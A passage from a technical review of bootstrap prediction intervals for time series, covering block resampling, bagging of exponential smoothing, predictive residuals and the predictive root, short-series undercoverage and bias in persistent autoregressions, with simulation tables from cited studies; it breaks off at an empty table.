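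Li reports coverage but not length, and block intervals can be longer than necessary when the model has too few lags. In such a model, the last residual helps to predict the next one. The simulated future starts from the last observation, but its first block of residuals is drawn without regard to the last residual. With known coefficients, the AR(1) forecast for Li's AR(2) series has an error standard deviation of 1.155 one step ahead, compared with 1 for the AR(2) forecast. The block interval is therefore 15% longer than the AR(2) interval, with the same average coverage. Its coverage also depends on the last two values. If they were 2 and then 0, the AR(1) forecast is 0 but the AR(2) forecast is −1, and the 90% block interval covers the next value only 81% of the time. If they were 1 and then 2, the two forecasts agree and coverage is 94%.

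Five steps ahead, the two intervals would have nearly the same length in a long series, so the three-point difference in Li's simulation is a real advantage in short ones. *Block bootstrap prediction intervals for parsimonious first-order vector autoregression* (Li, 2021) extends the method to several series at once by resampling two-dimensional blocks of residuals, which preserve correlation both between the series and over time.

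### Blocks of the remainder, and bagging

The third use is the most widespread, mainly because it is available in standard software. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez (2016), in *Bagging exponential smoothing methods using STL decomposition and Box–Cox transformation*, create artificial series in these steps:

1. Apply a Box–Cox transformation, with the power chosen from the data.
2. Separate the transformed series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder. For seasonal data they use STL, a method that estimates each component by repeated local smoothing.
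3. Resample the remainder with the moving block bootstrap. They draw two more blocks than the series needs and discard a random number of values from the beginning, so that a replicate can start in the middle of a block.
4. Add the trend and the seasonal pattern back, and reverse the transformation.

Blocks usually span two years, or 24 values for monthly data. R4DS's *Bootstrapping and bagging*, a set of notes on the textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, uses blocks of 8 for quarterly cement production in Australia. Two-year blocks can also carry over any seasonal pattern that the decomposition missed.

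The replicates are used for bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. The forecaster fits a model to the original series and to each replicate, then averages the point forecasts. The models are exponential smoothing models, which forecast from averages that give recent observations more weight. The working-paper version, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benitez (2014), tested the method on the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition. Bagging consistently beat ordinary exponential smoothing, and on the monthly series it beat every original entrant.

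Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, asked why this works. Replicates differ in their data, best-fitting model form, and estimated parameters. They isolated the effect of each difference on 4,004 competition series, with 99 replicates of each series. To isolate the effect of model form, for example, they recorded which form suited each replicate, fitted those forms to the original series, and weighted the forecasts by how often each form was chosen. The table gives the average percentage error (sMAPE, lower is better) with moving blocks.

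| What the replicates contribute | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one model from the original series) | 13.90 | 14.71 |
| Everything (bagging) | 13.70 | 14.04 |
| Only the form of the model | 13.65 | 13.99 |
| Only the parameters | 13.76 | 14.45 |
| Only the data | 13.95 | 14.48 |

Varying only the form of the model gave slightly more benefit than bagging. The choice of form can be very unstable. For one monthly series of 126 observations, the form that best fitted the original series was also the best for only 27 of the 99 replicates. Averaging over forms protects against a poor choice, and it can be done without resampling. Weighting the exponential smoothing models by an information criterion gave an error of 13.60.

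The finding concerns point forecasts, and Petropoulos and colleagues state that they did not compare prediction intervals. But it suggests that a bootstrap with a single fixed model leaves out uncertainty about the choice of model. They attribute the limited success of an earlier method by Cordeiro and Neves to the same omission. That method resampled the residuals of exponential smoothing with a sieve bootstrap but kept the same model for every replicate.

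### The spread of point forecasts is not a prediction interval

Bagging produces a hundred or so forecasts for each future date. The most common misuse of block resampling is to treat the range of these forecasts as a prediction interval. The forecasts differ because the models differ, but each one sets the future innovations to zero. Their range therefore reflects uncertainty in the forecast but omits the variation of future values around it.

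For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.6, innovations of variance 1, 50 observations and a last value of 2, the estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.113. Forecasts made from the last value therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the middle 95% of them run from 0.76 to 1.64. The next value is normal with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1, so it falls in that range only about a third of the time. The range from the smallest to the largest of 100 forecasts would contain it about 42% of the time.

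The 95% range is close to the confidence interval for the mean of the future value, so it shrinks as the series gets longer. With 500 observations, the range covers the next value only about 11% of the time.

If the forecaster applies each model to its own replicate, as in ordinary bagging, the forecasts also start from different last values. This widens their range unnecessarily, because the real last value is known. With raw blocks of 8 in the AR(1) example, the forecasts would be centred near 0 instead of 1.2, and their 95% range would cover the next value only about half the time.

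Software documentation differs on whether the spread of the replicates' point forecasts is a prediction interval. In the R forecast package, the limits are the smallest and largest point forecasts, and Bergmeir and Petropoulos warn that they "are not prediction intervals". The documentation of mlr3forecast, which calls the same function, labels this range a prediction interval, although users cannot set its nominal level. In Python, sktime's *BaggingForecaster* takes percentiles of the replicates' forecasts, which the documentation of an earlier version describes as prediction intervals.

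Heidrich, Gilda and Kiraly (2024), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasters with sktime and tsbootstrap*, used that forecaster to compare several resampling methods on electricity demand, sunspot and birth data. Resampling blocks of the series ranked ahead of resampling blocks of residuals for calibration on the electricity and birth data, but behind it on the sunspot data. The paper reports only ranks, so it does not show whether any of the intervals reached nominal coverage.

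Simulating a future path from each refitted model, as the refitting bootstrap does, fixes this by adding the missing innovations. In the AR(1) example, the range of 0.76 to 1.64 widens to about −0.81 to 3.21, which covers close to 95%.

Meira, Oliveira and de Menezes (2021), in *Point and interval forecasting of electricity supply via pruned ensembles*, use another repair. They compute a 95% interval by formula for each refitted exponential smoothing model, then take the median of the lower limits and the median of the upper limits. They tested this on monthly electricity supply in 16 countries, fitting the models to about 19 years of data and checking the forecasts against the 24 months to September 2020. The nominal 80% intervals covered close to 80% of the actual values, while those from a single exponential smoothing model covered almost 85%. At the 95% level, the average interval score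 (lower is better) was 7.27 for bagging, 7.68 for the single model and 8.61 for an automatically chosen ARIMA model. Discarding models with unusual limits before taking the median improved the bagged score slightly, to 7.25.

Taking the median of the models' limits accounts for future innovations but removes most of the disagreement between models. In the AR(1) example, half of the refitted models have an upper limit above $1.2 + 1.96$ and half below it, so the median is the plug-in limit. The method therefore protects against one badly chosen model but does not account for estimation error. Pooling the simulated futures of all the models and taking percentiles of the pool includes that error.

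### The two approaches on the same scale

A Box–Cox transformation helps both approaches. Without it, shocks from a period when the series was low are too small for today's higher level, whether the forecaster draws them singly or in blocks. After the transformation, the two approaches still differ in how they treat serial dependence.

| | Residuals one at a time | Blocks of residuals from an AR(1) | Blocks of the remainder |
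|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The model is right and the innovations are independent | The errors are stationary and their dependence fades within a block | The trend and season are right and the remainder is stationary |
| Dependence kept | All that the model describes, at every lag | The AR(1) part, plus correlation between errors within a block | Any dependence within a block, but none across joins |
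| Link to the latest observations | The last $p$ values, and the last $q$ residuals if there are moving-average terms | The last value only | None, unless the refitted model is applied to the real series |
| Main weakness in short series | Error in many coefficients | Few different sequences of shocks | Few different blocks, and a trend that never varies |

How much a wrong model costs depends on the horizon. Suppose the transformed series follows the AR(2) with coefficients 0.75 and −0.5, and the forecaster fits an AR(1). In a long series with normal innovations, nominal 90% intervals two steps ahead have these properties:

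| Method | Length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AR(2), residuals one at a time | 4.11 | 90% |
| AR(1), residuals one at a time | 4.25 | 87% |
| AR(1), blocks of residuals | 4.65 | 90% |

The AR(1) leaves neighbouring errors positively correlated, so they tend to add up over two steps, and resampling residuals one at a time misses this. Resampling blocks restores the average coverage, but the interval is 13% longer than that of the right model. One step ahead, both versions of the AR(1) interval already cover 90%. Blocks account for leftover correlation between future errors but cannot recover the information that a better model would have taken from the recent past.

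Blocks also preserve dependence that no linear model describes, such as the tendency of large shocks to follow large shocks in financial series. The simulated path then has calm and turbulent stretches of realistic length. However, the first block is drawn at random, whatever the current volatility, so an interval computed in a calm month will tend to be too wide over the next few steps, and one computed during a crisis too narrow. A model of the changing variance would start the path from an estimate of the current variance.

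The evidence for resampling blocks of residuals in short series is Li's simulation, in which it lost less coverage than fitting a longer autoregression. There is no comparable evidence for resampling blocks of the remainder, and that method has two drawbacks in its favoured setting. Five years of monthly data contain 37 possible blocks of 24 months, and each replicate uses three or four. Every replicate also has the same trend and seasonal pattern, so the refitted models' estimates of both vary too little. An interval that pools their simulations will therefore understate the uncertainty in the trend, which matters most at long horizons.

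No published study appears to compare the coverage of block and residual intervals on the same transformed scale. Li worked with untransformed simulated series. Pascual and colleagues tested only residual resampling on the log scale, and Meira and colleagues compared bagging with single models whose interval limits come from a formula.

The closest to a direct test is a side result of the electricity study, in which Meira and colleagues also resampled the remainder with the linear process bootstrap. This method removes the estimated correlations, resamples the resulting values one at a time and puts the correlations back. It resembles residual resampling, and the rest of the procedure, including the Box–Cox step, stayed the same. With 99 replicates, the average 95% interval score was 7.27 for moving blocks, 7.35 for circular blocks and 7.53 for the linear process bootstrap. With 999 replicates,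 the scores were 7.28, 7.32 and 7.45.

A difference of 2% to 4% across 16 series, in a test period that includes the pandemic, is weak evidence for blocks. The comparison also covers only how to generate the replicates, because in all three cases the limits came from the exponential smoothing formula. For series of this length, the choice between blocks and single values seems to matter less than the choice between one model and many, since the single exponential smoothing model scored 7.68, worse than any of the three.

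### Which to use

Residual resampling with refitting should be the default. The forecaster transforms the series to stabilize its variance, fits an ARIMA model or a sieve autoregression to the transformed series, and checks whether the residuals are still correlated. If they are not, resampling in blocks has no correlation to preserve and only reduces the variety of simulated futures.

If the residuals are correlated, adding lags is the better first step, since a better model shortens the interval as well as correcting its coverage. Blocks of residuals are worth using when the series is too short to support those lags. They did better in Li's results at around 50 observations when the leftover dependence was strong. The blocks should be at least as long as the horizon if the data allow it, because shocks from different blocks are independent.

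Resampling blocks of the remainder is suited to series with trend and seasonality when the form of the model is uncertain. The forecaster should use the replicates to choose and refit models, then apply each model to the real transformed series and simulate futures from the end of that series with resampled residuals. The forecaster should then convert the simulated futures to the original units and pool them to form the interval.

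## Short series: estimation error and residuals that are too small

Intervals from a short series undercover even when the model is correct. There are few residuals from which to judge the tails of the innovations, those residuals tend to be smaller than the innovations, and the estimated coefficients differ from the true ones.

### What each cause costs

When the innovations are normal, regression theory gives a rough size for each effect. An AR(1) model with a constant, fitted to 25 observations, has 24 residuals and two estimated coefficients. A nominal 95% plug-in interval one step ahead then loses coverage in stages:

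- Least squares picks the coefficients that make the residuals small, so the squared residuals add up to about 22 times the innovation variance instead of 24 times. A forecaster who divides by 24 anyway gets an interval about 4% too short, which covers 94.0%.
- Errors in the two coefficients add about 2/24 to the variance of the forecast error. Coverage falls to 92.9%.
- The estimated variance is too low in some samples and too high in others, and the two do not cancel. An interval that is 10% too short loses 2.8 points of coverage, while one that is 10% too long gains 1.9. Coverage falls to 91.5%.

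In simulations of this case, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero found that the plug-in interval covered 91.3%. With 50 observations, the same arithmetic gives 93.4%, and they found 93.3%. Coverage falls quickly as the number of coefficients grows. By this calculation, an AR(6) model with a constant would cover about 90% with 50 observations and only 79% with 25.

If the innovations are normal, the usual regression formula corrects for all three effects one step ahead. It divides the sum of squared residuals by 22, adds the variance from estimating the coefficients, and replaces 1.96 with 2.07, the corresponding value for a $t$ distribution with 22 degrees of freedom. With 25 observations, the interval needed to reach 95% coverage is about 4.27 long on average, compared with 3.92 for a forecaster who knows the true model. But 24 residuals are too few to establish that the innovations are normal, and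 the formula does not carry over exactly to longer horizons. The bootstrap repairs do not require normal innovations and can be used at longer horizons.

### Too few residuals in the tails

By the earlier count of ranks, having only 24 residuals limits the fixed-parameter bootstrap's nominal 95% interval to about 92% coverage one step ahead, even if the residuals equal the true innovations. The next value falls outside the interval 4% of the time on each side, for any continuous innovation distribution.

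The range of 24 normal values with variance 1 averages 3.90, almost exactly the ideal 3.92, so the interval is about the right length on average. But the range varies a lot between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and short ranges lose more coverage than long ones gain.

The same reasoning about ranks gives the average one-step coverage figures below for other cases, assuming that the residuals equal the true innovations and the number of replicates is very large.

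| Nominal coverage | 24 residuals | 49 residuals | 99 residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 84% | 88% | 90% |
| 95% | 92% | 92% | 94% |
| 99% | 92% | 96% | 98% |

With 24 residuals, the 95% and 99% intervals are the same, because the most extreme residuals set the limits of both. Going from 24 residuals to 49 does not help at the 95% level, because the limits move in to the second most extreme residuals.

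The restriction is looser at longer horizons, since 24 residuals can form 13,824 sequences of three shocks. Refitting also loosens it one step ahead, because each replicate has slightly different coefficients, so some simulated values fall beyond the forecast plus the largest residual.

Another repair is to add a little random noise to each resampled residual, which fills the gaps between residuals and extends the tails. Wu and Politis add normal noise in their proofs, which require the simulated innovations to have a continuous distribution, but omit it in practice as negligible. With 24 residuals, it may not be negligible. Noise with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the innovations would raise the standard deviation of the simulated shocks by about 4%. Wu and Politis did not test this in their simulations, so how much noise to add in a short series remains a matter of judgment.

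### Rescaling the residuals

The simplest correction for residuals that are too small is to multiply them by Stine's factor, $\sqrt{(n-p)/(n-2p)}$, which allows for the $p$ autoregressive coefficients. With 25 observations the factor is 1.02 for an AR(1) model, so rescaling hardly matters, but it is 1.21 for an AR(6). If the innovations are normal, residuals that are too small by a factor of 1.21 would by themselves reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 89%. With 50 observations the factor for an AR(6) is 1.08.

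The factor does not count the constant. If the model has one, counting it gives a factor of 1.04 for the AR(1) and 1.26 for the AR(6).

Rescaling corrects the average size of the residuals, but least squares does not shrink them all equally. An unusually large past value pulls the fitted line towards the observation that follows it, so the residual there shrinks the most.

### Predictive residuals

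A predictive residual avoids this shrinkage because the observation has no influence on its own prediction. Pan and Politis use such residuals in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions*. For each time point $t$, the forecaster removes the data point that pairs $y_t$ with its $p$ predecessors, estimates the coefficients from the remaining points, and uses those coefficients to predict $y_t$. The predictive residual is the error of that prediction.

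In the six-observation series used earlier (1, −1, 0, 0, 2, 2), the full data give a coefficient of 0.5. Without the last pair, in which a 2 follows a 2, the coefficient is −0.5. The model then predicts −1 for the last observation, which is 2, so the predictive residual is 3, compared with an ordinary residual of 1.

| Previous value | Observation | Residual | Predictive residual |
|---|---|---|---|
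| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Stine's factor would multiply every residual by 1.12, whereas the predictive residuals change most where the previous value was large and not at all where it was zero.

With least squares, the predictive residuals can be computed from a single fit. Each equals $\hat a_t/(1-v_t)$, where $v_t$ is the leverage, a measure of how strongly an observation affects its own fitted value. In an AR(1) model without a constant, the leverage is $y_{t-1}^2$ divided by the sum of squares of $y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}$. Other estimators generally require fitting the model $n-p$ times.

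Novo and Sánchez-Sellero use a slightly stricter definition. They drop every term that involves $y_t$, including those that use it to predict later values. In the example, the first predictive residual becomes −2 instead of −1.8.

Predictive residuals are larger on average than the true innovations, because each one also contains the estimation error of a model fitted without that point. For an AR(6) with 25 observations, ordinary residuals are typically about 0.83 times as large as the innovations, and predictive residuals about 1.2 times. A bootstrap that also refits the coefficients therefore counts some estimation error twice. The extra width is useful in a short series because it compensates for having few residuals. In a long series the two kinds of residuals become equivalent, because removing one point hardly changes the fit. *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric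 autoregressions via bootstrap* (2023) relies on this equivalence to extend its theorems from ordinary to predictive residuals.

### The predictive root

The percentile methods simulate the future value itself. The model-free method described earlier instead simulates the predictive root, $y_{n+h} - \hat y_{n+h}$, and the same idea works for an AR($p$) model. The forward version has these steps:

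1. Fit the model, compute the point forecast $\hat y_{n+h}$ with all future innovations set to zero, and centre the predictive residuals.
2. Generate an artificial series from the fitted model and resampled residuals, and estimate new coefficients $\hat\phi^*$ from it.
3. Return to the last $p$ real observations and compute the point forecast $\hat y^*_{n+h}$ that the new coefficients give.
4. From the same observations, simulate a future value $y^*_{n+h}$ with the original coefficients $\hat\phi$ and freshly drawn residuals.
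5. Subtract to get one replicate of the predictive root, $y^*_{n+h} - \hat y^*_{n+h}$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 and find the percentiles $q(\alpha/2)$ and $q(1-\alpha/2)$ of the roots. The interval is

$$\big[\hat y_{n+h} + q(\alpha/2),\ \hat y_{n+h} + q(1-\alpha/2)\big].$$

The original estimates generated the artificial series, so they are its true coefficients. The new coefficients are what a forecaster would estimate from that series. Step 5 therefore gives the error of a forecaster who uses estimated coefficients when the true ones generate the future. The refitting bootstrap instead generates the future with the new coefficients.

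For an AR(1) model without a constant, one step ahead, the two methods differ only in a sign:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{refitting bootstrap:}\quad & \hat\phi_1 y_n + (\hat\phi^*_1 - \hat\phi_1)\,y_n + a^*_{n+1},\\
\text{predictive root:}\quad & \hat\phi_1 y_n - (\hat\phi^*_1 - \hat\phi_1)\,y_n + a^*_{n+1}.
\end{aligned}
$$

In the six-observation example, one artificial series gave a new coefficient of 0.65, and the first shock was 0.6. The refitting bootstrap gives a simulated value of 1.90. With the same draws, the original coefficient gives a future value of 1.6 and the new one gives a forecast of 1.30, so the root, which is the difference between them, is 0.30. Adding the root to the point forecast of 1 gives 1.30.

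If the new coefficients scatter evenly around the original ones, the sign makes no difference to the interval. It matters when they tend to fall on one side, as they do in strongly persistent series.

Other versions keep the same structure. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero replace step 2 with random weights. The model-based procedure in *Predictive inference for locally stationary time series* first removes a slowly changing mean and variance, then applies the steps to an autoregression for what remains. In a nonlinear model, setting future innovations to zero does not give the mean of the future value more than one step ahead, so Wu and Politis compute both forecasts as the mean or median of simulated paths.

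### Pertinence

Since consistency cannot separate refitting from fixed parameters, Politis proposed a stricter requirement called pertinence. It splits the one-step predictive root, and its bootstrap copy, into estimation error and innovation:

$$y_{n+1} - \hat y_{n+1} = A_n + a_{n+1}, \qquad y^*_{n+1} - \hat y^*_{n+1} = A^*_n + a^*_{n+1}.$$

Here $A_n$ is the estimation error defined at the start, a combination of the coefficient errors and the last $p$ observations. $A^*_n$ is the same combination with $\hat\phi - \hat\phi^*$ in place of $\phi - \hat\phi$. A method is pertinent if, in long series,

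- the distribution of $\sqrt n\,A^*_n$ approaches that of $\sqrt n\,A_n$,
- the distribution of $a^*_{n+1}$ approaches that of $a_{n+1}$,
- and $A^*_n$ and $a^*_{n+1}$ are independent.

Multiplying by $\sqrt n$ keeps the estimation error from disappearing as the series grows. For an AR(1) model with coefficient 0.6, no constant and a last value of 2, the standard deviation of $\sqrt n\,A_n$ is about 1.6 in any long series. The fixed-parameter bootstrap never changes the coefficients, so its $A^*_n$ is always zero and the method, though consistent, is not pertinent.

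Novo and Sánchez-Sellero prove pertinence for their predictive-root method, and Wu and Politis do so for nonlinear autoregressions of known form. The refitting bootstrap should satisfy essentially the same condition, because in long series the estimation error is approximately normal and centred on zero, so changing its sign barely affects its distribution. The requirement therefore mainly rules out methods that keep the coefficients fixed. It concerns long series, so it does not guarantee any particular coverage with 25 observations.

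### Separating the two repairs

The journal version of the nonlinear study, Wu and Politis (2024), *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models*, measured predictive residuals and the predictive root separately. For each setting they simulated 5,000 series with one future value each, so a coverage figure near 95% has a standard error of about 0.3 points. Their intervals without the predictive root use fixed parameters. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals from 50 observations for three models with normal innovations:

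- A threshold model, whose coefficient is 0.1 after a negative value and 0.8 after a positive one.
- A threshold model that uses three lags after a negative value and one after a positive value.
- A logarithmic model, $y_t = \log(10 + 5e^{0.9y_{t-1}}) + a_t$.

| Model | Steps ahead | Fixed parameters, ordinary residuals | Fixed parameters, predictive residuals | Predictive root, ordinary residuals | Predictive root, predictive residuals |
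|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-lag threshold | 1 | 91.7% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| One-lag threshold | 5 | 92.2% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Three-lag threshold | 1 | 89.8% | 92.6% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| Three-lag threshold | 5 | 89.3% | 92.1% | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 90.6% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| Logarithmic | 5 | 85.3% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 90.4% |

Each repair helps by itself, and together they raise coverage by about two to five percentage points. The gain is largest for the model with the most lags. Predictive residuals are computed only once and add no simulation time, so they are an easy improvement to the fixed-parameter bootstrap.

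Predictive residuals made little difference in a fourth model, whose innovation variance depends on the last value. With fixed parameters, one-step-ahead coverage was 90.6% using ordinary residuals and 90.3% using predictive ones. Wu and Politis rescale the residuals in such models to variance 1, which removes most of the extra size that makes predictive residuals useful.

The repairs lengthen the intervals in the three-lag model. Five steps ahead, the average length is 9.03 with both repairs, compared with 5.65 for an interval from the true model. Some estimates from 50 observations are close to non-stationary, and their simulated forecasts spread very widely. Wu and Politis reran the simulation when they saw abnormally large or small predictions, so the figures leave out the worst cases. In the logarithmic model, coverage five steps ahead is only 90.4% even with both repairs. Wu and Politis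 suspect that the model's constant, 10, is hard to estimate.

With 400 observations, the four methods are within a point of one another in all three models.

### A comparison on a linear model

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero compared the linear methods directly in simulations. For each setting, they generated 500 series and drew 1,000 futures for each series to measure the conditional coverage of every interval. The series had between 25 and 1,000 observations, and the innovations followed a normal distribution, a $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom or a chi-squared distribution with 5. They computed 90% and 95% intervals up to four steps ahead, with 1,000 replicates for the autoregressive methods.

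The table shows their results for an AR(1) with coefficient 0.6, normal innovations and nominal 95% intervals. The average length is in brackets. The last row is for an interval from the true model.

| Method | 25 obs., 1 step | 25 obs., 3 steps | 50 obs., 1 step | 50 obs., 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 91.3% (3.72) | 89.0% (4.35) | 93.3% (3.81) | 92.1% (4.55) |
| Fixed-parameter bootstrap | 90.9% (3.87) | 88.7% (4.39) | 92.2% (3.82) | 92.0% (4.58) |
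| Backward refitting | 91.9% (3.95) | 89.7% (4.51) | 93.4% (3.94) | 92.3% (4.62) |
| Forward refitting, least squares | 91.9% (3.98) | 90.1% (4.57) | 93.5% (3.96) | 92.5% (4.65) |
| Forward refitting, least absolute errors | 92.8% (4.20) | 91.8% (4.95) | 94.0% (4.05) | 93.2% (4.83) |
| Pan–Politis (predictive root and residuals) | 93.8% (4.29) | 92.0% (5.03) | 94.3% (4.10) | 93.5% (4.88) |
| Random weights, percentile | 93.2% (4.18) | 93.2% (5.52) | 93.9% (4.03) | 94.1% (5.08) |
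| Random weights, predictive root | 93.6% (4.40) | 93.4% (5.63) | 94.3% (4.13) | 94.2% (5.10) |
| True model | 95% (3.92) | 95% (4.78) | 95% (3.92) | 95% (4.78) |

The standard errors of the coverage figures are between 0.2 and 0.35 points with 25 observations, and 0.2 or less with 50.

With 25 observations, the fixed-parameter bootstrap's one-step-ahead coverage is 4.1 percentage points below 95%. The lack of residuals in the tails accounts for about three of these points, so estimation error and shrunken residuals explain only the remaining one. Refitting raises coverage by one point, and the Pan–Politis method raises it by nearly three. The Pan–Politis intervals have an average length of 4.29, almost the same as the 4.27 needed under regression theory. The predictive root and residuals thus add about the right width without assuming normality.

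For forecasts three steps ahead, the plug-in, fixed-parameter and least-squares refitting intervals are all shorter on average than the interval from the true model. The random-weights percentile method has the best balance here. It covers 93.2%, against 92.0% for Pan–Politis, and Novo and Sánchez-Sellero report that the difference is statistically significant. But its intervals average 5.52 in length, 15% above the ideal and 10% above Pan–Politis.

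Random weights explain only part of the improvement, since these methods also minimise absolute errors. Switching forward refitting from least squares to least absolute errors adds 1.6 points of coverage three steps ahead, and replacing the artificial series with random weights adds another 1.5. With normal innovations, least absolute errors give noisier coefficients, with about 57% more variance in long series. The bootstrap reproduces this extra noise, which makes the intervals longer. Some of the gain in coverage therefore comes from a less precise estimator.

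The weights themselves help only at three steps ahead, not at one. This is probably because coefficients re-estimated on artificial series tend to be too small, which narrows intervals at longer horizons, whereas random weights avoid this bias.

With 50 observations, the methods rank in much the same order, but the differences are smaller. The repairs add one or two percentage points of coverage over the plug-in interval, and every method except the fixed-parameter bootstrap covers at least 93% one step ahead. With several hundred observations, the choice of method matters little for a model with so few coefficients.

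### Coverage in a single series

A forecaster has only one series, and the coverage of its interval can be far from the average. The standard errors in the study imply that, three steps ahead with 25 observations, conditional coverage has a standard deviation across series of about 6 points for the random-weights percentile interval and 7 for the plug-in interval. The repairs raise average coverage but don't make it much less variable across series. Having a longer series reduces this variation more, to about 4 points for both intervals with 50 observations.

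The improvement is clearer in the share of series whose interval covers at least 95% of futures. For forecasts three steps ahead from 25 observations, that share is 22% for the plug-in interval, 28% for forward refitting with least squares, 40% for Pan–Politis and 49% for random weights.

### Skewed and heavy-tailed innovations

The chi-squared distribution has a long right tail. With 25 observations, the one-step results for nominal 95% intervals were as follows.

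| Method | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 92.8% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| Fixed-parameter bootstrap | 91.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Forward refitting, least squares | 93.5% | 2.4% | 4.2% |
| Pan–Politis | 94.9% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Random weights, percentile | 94.1% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

With the fixed-parameter bootstrap, close to 4% of values fall below the interval and close to 4% fall above it, which follows from the argument about ranks for any distribution. Refitting halves the share below the interval, where the distribution is densest, but leaves the share above it unchanged. A sample of 24 draws rarely includes values far out in a long tail, so every repaired method still misses too many high values.

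The Pan–Politis interval's average coverage is very close to nominal, but the interval is 15% longer than the one from the true model (13.8 against 11.95), and its misses are unbalanced. Three steps ahead, it covers 92.5% and the random-weights percentile interval covers 93.4%. For most methods, the misses are more even at longer horizons, because a sum of several skewed shocks is less skewed than a single shock.

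With 50 observations, the plug-in interval covers 94.3% of future values one step ahead, close to the nominal level, but 5.5% fall above it and only 0.2% below. The random-weights percentile interval covers 94.7%, with 3.1% above and 2.2% below.

Novo and Sánchez-Sellero compared an AR(6) model, with coefficients 0.75, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with the AR(2) made of the first two, using $t$ innovations with 3 degrees of freedom. They plotted the conditional coverage of nominal 95% intervals three steps ahead for all 500 series. The distributions had a long tail of very low coverage, which was worst for the AR(6) with 50 observations. The two random-weights methods had the fewest series with very low coverage, and their coverage changed little between the AR(2) and the AR(6).

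This result supports using least absolute errors when large shocks are common, but the innovations in this comparison favour that estimator. With them, its variance in long series is about 38% lower than that of least squares, whereas with normal innovations it is higher. The study does not show whether random weights would keep their advantage in an AR(6) with normal innovations.

### Choosing a repair

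For a short autoregression with roughly normal innovations, the Pan–Politis method works well one step ahead, but random weights do better three steps ahead. With heavy-tailed innovations, random weights do better at both horizons. In the R package by Novo and Sánchez-Sellero, `pi_PP` runs the Pan–Politis method, and `pi_AR_proot` combines random weights with the predictive root.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle at these lengths. For a series of 50 observations, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero report 1.49 seconds for Pan–Politis and 0.93 seconds for random weights with the predictive root. With 500 observations, the times rise to 5.59 and 2.12 seconds, but the repairs are much less necessary for series that long.

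A more flexible model does not fix undercoverage in a short series. The study also included quantile autoregressions, whose coefficients can vary with the size of the shock. With 25 observations from the AR(1) with normal innovations, their nominal 95% one-step-ahead intervals covered between 85.4% and 90.4%, because they estimate many more coefficients from the same data.

Real data show roughly the same ranking. Novo and Sánchez-Sellero forecast the half-yearly US unemployment rate from 1948 to 2025 by fitting an AR(2) to successive windows of 50 observations. One step ahead, the nominal 95% intervals covered 93.1% with both the plug-in formula and Pan–Politis, and 92.2% with the random-weights percentile method. Four steps ahead, coverage was 82.4% for the plug-in formula, 88.2% for Pan–Politis and 92.2% for random weights, with average interval lengths of 4.93, 6.33 and 7.23 percentage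 points respectively. Each figure comes from about 100 overlapping forecasts, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the ten-point gap between plug-in and random-weights coverage at four steps is harder to attribute to chance.

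## Series with strong persistence: biased coefficients and longer horizons

In the unemployment example, the plug-in interval had much lower coverage four steps ahead than one step ahead. Unemployment is persistent, meaning that shocks to it fade slowly, so the coefficients of an autoregression fitted to it add up to nearly 1. Least squares tends to underestimate such coefficients, and the resulting forecast error grows with the horizon.

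### Why least squares underestimates persistence

In an AR(1) model with mean zero, the error in the least-squares coefficient is

$$\hat\phi_1 - \phi_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n} y_{t-1} a_t}{\sum_{t=2}^{n} y_{t-1}^2}.$$

The numerator averages zero, because each innovation is independent of the value before it. But the innovations also affect the denominator. Suppose the coefficient is 0.9 and the current value is 2. An innovation of 1 adds 2 to the numerator and takes the series to 2.8, which adds 7.84 to the denominator. An innovation of −1 subtracts 2 from the numerator but adds only 0.64 to the denominator, because the series falls to 0.8. Positive numerators therefore tend to come with larger denominators than negative ones, so the average error is negative.

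The average error in the estimated coefficient is about $-2\phi_1/n$. With a coefficient of 0.9 and 25 observations, the estimates average about 0.828. The bias is larger if the model has a constant, because the fitted mean follows the observed values and the series seems to return to it faster than it really does. For this case, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, give the approximation $-(1+3\phi_1)/n$, which lowers the average estimate in the same example to 0.752. The bias also depends on whether the model includes a time trend (Berkowitz and Kilian, 1996, *Recent Developments in Bootstrapping Time Series*).

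Bias matters more in persistent series because the random part of the estimation error is smaller. With 25 observations and no constant, the estimate of a coefficient of 0.6 has a bias of 0.048 and a standard deviation of 0.16. At 0.9, the bias is 0.072 and the standard deviation is 0.087. The same bias affects intervals for the coefficient itself. In the simulations in *Near-Unit-Root Theory for Affine Processes* (2026), which studies a different class of persistent models, bias made bootstrap confidence intervals undercover almost systematically.

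### How the error grows with the horizon

An $h$-step AR(1) forecast multiplies the last value by $\hat\phi_1^h$. If the coefficient is 8% too low, the forecast is too close to zero by 8% after one step, 28% after four and 57% after ten. The interval is also too short, because shocks fade faster in the fitted model than in the actual series.

The table shows both effects for a series with coefficient 0.9, normal innovations with variance 1 and a last value of 3. The forecaster estimates the coefficient as 0.828, and the nominal coverage is 95%.

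| Steps ahead | Correct centre | Plug-in centre | Correct length | Plug-in length | Plug-in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
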